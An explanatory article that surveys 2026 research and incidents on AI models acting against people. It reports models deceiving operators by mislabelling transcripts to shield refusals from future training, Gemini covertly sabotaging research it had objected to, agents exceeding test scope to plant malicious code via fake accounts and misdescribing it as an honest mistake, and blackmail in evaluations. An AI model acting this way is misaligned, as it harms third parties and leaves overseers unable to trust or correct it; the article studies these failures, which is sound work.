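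Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on this evaluation, according to The Next Web (2026). Haiku 4.5's zero may not reflect a general improvement, because Anthropic trained it and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test, according to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing people, but in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The later models' zeros are better evidence of a general improvement, although their training data may have included descriptions of the experiment.

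### Sabotage for a cause

A year later, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, searched for new failures in simulated workplaces. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro works for a fictional research team that wants to remove part of a model's ability to report on itself. The scenario's message history shows Gemini objecting, because the model could then no longer withdraw its consent, and the team overruling it. Gemini secretly undermined the work while presenting it as legitimate in 11 of 20 runs, and interfered openly in eight more. Eleven other models covertly sabotaged the work in only one of 220 runs, though most of them sometimes interfered and told the team.

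Gemini's sabotage was a means of stopping an experiment it had objected to. But the researchers wrote the earlier objections, so Gemini was partly continuing a character they had given it. They also searched for scenarios that would produce failures, and adjusted this one using Gemini in particular. Lynch and colleagues therefore warn against using the rates to rank models.

In their cleanest experiment, models graded transcripts in which another model had refused an order on ethical grounds, such as an order to help run a political surveillance system. The correct label was "non-compliant". When the instructions included a sentence explaining that developers would use transcripts with this label to discourage such behaviour in future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6 per cent of 90 attempts. The figure was 27.8 per cent without that sentence, and 16.7 per cent when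 the instructions attached the same consequence to the label "compliant" instead. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4 per cent of attempts in the first version and 3.3 per cent in the last.

Only the consequence changed, while the transcripts and the correct answer stayed the same. The models changed their answers in ways that would protect the refusals, which is much stronger evidence of goal-directed behaviour than a sinister-looking transcript. However, a stricter definition of the labels cut Mythos Preview's error rate to 6.7 per cent, mostly because the model declined to answer. Models from other developers gave wrong labels much less often, but the transcripts were about issues that Claude models tend to prioritise.

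In this experiment, the models deceived their operators to protect behaviour that many people would approve of. The deception wasn't hostility towards humanity, but it meant the operators could not rely on the labels, and a model with worse values could deceive its operators in the same way for worse reasons.

Some of the harm in these simulations came from models obeying a user. When a fictional company founder asked for help hiding a suspicious payment from his investors, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 tampered with company records in 20 of 20 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. This is misuse because the motive is the founder's, and the model disregards the investors' losses. In a few other runs, GPT-5.5 instead warned the investors from the founder's laptop.

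Lynch and colleagues also mention a case outside the laboratory. A volunteer who maintains a widely used programming library rejected a contribution from an AI agent, and the agent published an article attacking him personally to pressure him into accepting it. If that account of its purpose is right, the agent used harm to a real person's reputation to pursue a very minor goal.

### An attack on a real programmer

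The best-documented incident happened during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. The institute was measuring how well seven models could carry out cyberattacks. Each had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network, an exercise called "capture the flag". According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the conditions were deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off.

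Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reported that models took 19 actions outside the scope of the test across 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of that model's 43 runs.

UK AISI has also tested whether models will sabotage safety research, but this incident involved people outside the test. In the worst run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then decided that the target network might use software from a public code-sharing site, and picked a project there whose maintainer had no part in the exercise. It submitted a malicious change to the project and created fake accounts to press for its approval. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), another developer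 noticed what the code did and warned the maintainer. Mythos 5 called the code an "honest mistake", pretended to fix it and tried again, stopping only when the run reached its length limit. The maintainer rejected the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

The plan depended on deceiving the maintainer, so the deception was clearly a means to an end. But Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that the maintainer was a "persona" that was part of the exercise. If it believed this, any harm to a real person would have been an accident. The institute's first report, quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's weblog, left open how far the model had recognised its targets as real people.

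### What changed when the target was clearly real

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this for UK AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of its earlier progress. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet was real. They then let the model continue with a simulated internet. Separately, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

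With about four edits, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When it carried on with the task, however, it kept attacking in all 25 runs, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25. (With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 30 per cent.)

Information about harm hardly affected what the model did, but an order affected it a great deal. This counts against an innocent mistake, since the model could work out, when asked, that a real person would suffer. It also counts against any strong wish to harm the maintainer, because a model with such a wish would probably not have yielded to one line in a summary. The results fit a model that gives other people's interests very little weight while it is working on a task. By the definitions used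 so far, the model was hostile in the narrow sense that it was ready to deceive and compromise someone on purpose, but it was otherwise indifferent.

Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In 90 per cent of its answers, Mythos 5 cited as evidence a project file meant for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. In 12 per cent it cited the year, 2026, though that was the correct year. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that the motive was to complete the task.

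Anthropic found the same pattern in four other incidents, which it investigated in September 2026. In one, Mythos 5 was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. It published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems installed the package. The model then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Anthropic later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the history of the task. They were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real, so lack of ability alone does not explain the original model's failure to do so.

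Anthropic's Mythos 5 eventually stopped when researchers gave it unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. UK AISI's model did not stop after 16 edits to the summary it was working from. The two tests began from different points in different attacks, which may explain the difference. Some of the edits also contradicted other parts of the summary.

### How newer models compared

Järviniemi and colleagues also put eight models through 100 simulated exercises, each of which offered a chance to attack an uninvolved third party:

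| Model | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code | Main reason the model gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
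| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected an attack to be too difficult, so a more capable model with the same attitude might attack. OpenAI's next two models did attack more often. But GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89 per cent of runs it correctly wrote that the results it was getting were fabricated.

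The Claude models released after Mythos 5 did much better. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic partly credits improved training, while UK AISI cannot rule out that the newer models recognised the test. Mythos 5 considered the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, and its successors considered it far more often. In Anthropic's own simulated version of the software-library incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

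The test results improved, but it is uncertain whether behavior outside the tests did too. These tests cannot distinguish a model that behaves well because it detects that it is being tested from one that would behave well anyway.

### Five explanations

Researchers have offered several explanations of why a model would behave like this, and they predict different things:

| Explanation | Why the model does harm | What would support it |
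|---|---|---|
| Stable goals | It wants something of its own, whatever its task | It pursues the same aim in unrelated tasks, even at the task's expense |
| Over-persistence | It keeps trying to finish its task and neglects the limits | It drops the harmful plan once it has a permitted way to finish |
| Reward-seeking | It wants the score or approval that training gave it | It follows what it thinks the grader wants, even against its user's wishes |
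| Role-play | It acts as an AI would in a story of this kind | A new name or genre changes its behaviour, though the stakes are the same |
| Incoherent error | It has no consistent aim | Repeated runs go wrong in unrelated ways |

Over-persistence fits the July incident best. Mythos 5 turned to the maintainer only after permitted methods had failed, and mistakes in some of the exercises made the intended solution unavailable. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in the incidents it investigated, and it describes the problem as recklessness combined with biased reasoning. Giving the model the hidden data halfway through an attack would test this directly. If it kept attacking, persistence in the task could not be the whole explanation.

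Reward-seeking is hard to distinguish from over-persistence, because models usually earn rewards by finishing tasks. Reward-seeking could also mean either that a model deliberately aims for the reward or that past rewards left it with bad habits. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest the second. They think training may have favoured models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion lets the task continue. Anthropic found biased reasoning in its training records, but it did not become more common as training went on, so training doesn't seem to have rewarded it directly. Neither group identified a definite cause.

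The evidence for stable goals is mixed. In many transcripts from the labelling experiment, some Claude models acted on a preference about how developers train future models. Apollo Research reported related behaviour in October 2026, in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, occasionally reasoned unprompted about how its actions during training would affect later models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. No one was harmed, and the goals may have been good, but Apollo is concerned that the same reasoning would preserve a bad goal just as well. Theorists of instrumental convergence predicted this kind of goal protection, although occasional remarks in a chain of thought are much weaker evidence than a change in behaviour under controlled conditions.

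### Do models learn hostility from stories?

Kutasov and colleagues mostly attribute the 2025 blackmail to role-play. When they trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of the safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, and none of it showed a model using tools on its own, as the blackmail scenario required. They think the model therefore fell back on what it had learned from its pretraining text, treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story, and did what an AI in such a story would do.

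In a test scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The name doesn't change what the model could gain by sabotage, so a fixed goal would not explain the difference. But the model still misbehaved fairly often when the AI was called Claude, so the name explains only part of its behavior.

The researchers also generated stories in which AI characters behave well, without mentioning blackmail, and trained a model on them along with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character it wants Claude to have. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent. The whole drop can't be attributed to the stories, because the training included the other documents too, though a smaller experiment with stories alone also reduced misbehaviour. The benefit of these stories also does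 not prove that stories about badly behaved AI caused the blackmail.

Tice and colleagues (2026) tested that more directly in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch with varying amounts of text about AI in the training data. Adding synthetic documents about misbehaving AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment score from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training to turn the models into assistants weakened these effects but did not remove them.

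This is good evidence that what people write about AI affects how models behave, but the models were far smaller than the ones in the July incident, and choosing an option in a short written scenario is different from working on a cyberattack for hours. The added documents were also synthetic and more concentrated than anything on the ordinary internet. Mythos 5 was taking part in a technical exercise, not a story about a threatened machine, so this doesn't show that deleting *The Terminator* from the training data would have stopped it.

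Hostile behavior is still worrying when role-play explains it, because an executive who receives a blackmail message has the same problem whether the sender wants to survive or is imitating a character who does. The cause does affect the remedy, though. Giving a model better stories to learn from might change a habit it picked up from fiction, but would probably do less about a habit that training had rewarded.

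Kutasov and colleagues found that training Sonnet 4 on transcripts in which an AI behaved well in similar scenarios reduced misbehaviour from 22 to 15 per cent. When the transcripts also explained the ethical reasons for the behaviour, it fell to about 3 per cent. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised people on their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well. This is hard to reconcile with the model being strongly attached to a harmful goal, since a small amount of training on giving advice would be unlikely to remove one.

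### Consistent aims or scattered errors?

Hägele and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether capable models fail in a consistent direction. They use a standard way of dividing up errors:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that repeats on every attempt, as with a bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too heavy, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. Incoherence here means variance divided by total error, so a model that is always wrong in the same way scores 0 and one whose errors come entirely from variance scores 1.

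Hägele and colleagues found that errors became more incoherent the longer models spent reasoning and acting. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but often equally or less coherent on hard ones. The researchers conclude that future failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

Mythos 5 looks like an exception, because it continued its attack in all 25 runs, though this was partly because every run started with the attack already under way. In the 100 varied exercises, it attempted delivery in 60 per cent. In the incidents that Anthropic investigated, the models attacked different targets in different ways, but always to solve the exercise they were working on. Pursuing one outcome by different routes is characteristic of goal-directed behaviour, so these cases do not look like random error, but the models were pursuing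 the goal their users had set.

Averages can also hide the failures that matter most. A model could be incoherent on nearly all hard tasks and still consistently pursue one harmful aim in a rare situation.

### The lesson of the talking apes

Researchers at UK AISI had warned against reading too much into such behaviour a year before their own incident. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers were excited by anecdotes such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. Later analysis of another chimpanzee, Nim, suggested that many of his signs were imitations of his teachers or responses to their prompts.

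Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in some AI research: too much reliance on anecdotes, too few control conditions, no clear theory of what scheming is, and words such as "pretend" that assume the conclusion. They don't deny that models might scheme, but want researchers to state a hypothesis and compare the behaviour with and without the supposed motive.

By that standard, the evidence has improved. The labelling experiment has a proper comparison because it reverses the consequence and keeps everything else the same. Järviniemi and colleagues vary the evidence about the maintainer one step at a time. The evidence from the Gemini sabotage is weaker because the researchers chose the scenario for its results and no version removes Gemini's earlier objections.

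People can also be too quick to conclude that a model meant no harm. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude appeared to have attacked real companies because it believed they were part of a simulation. By September the company had concluded that this explanation relied too heavily on what Claude had written about its own beliefs.

In one of the incidents, an unreleased research model broke into outside systems and stopped as soon as it realised they were real. It appeared to have made an honest mistake and corrected it, but when Anthropic reran the episode from the same point, the model kept attacking in most runs.
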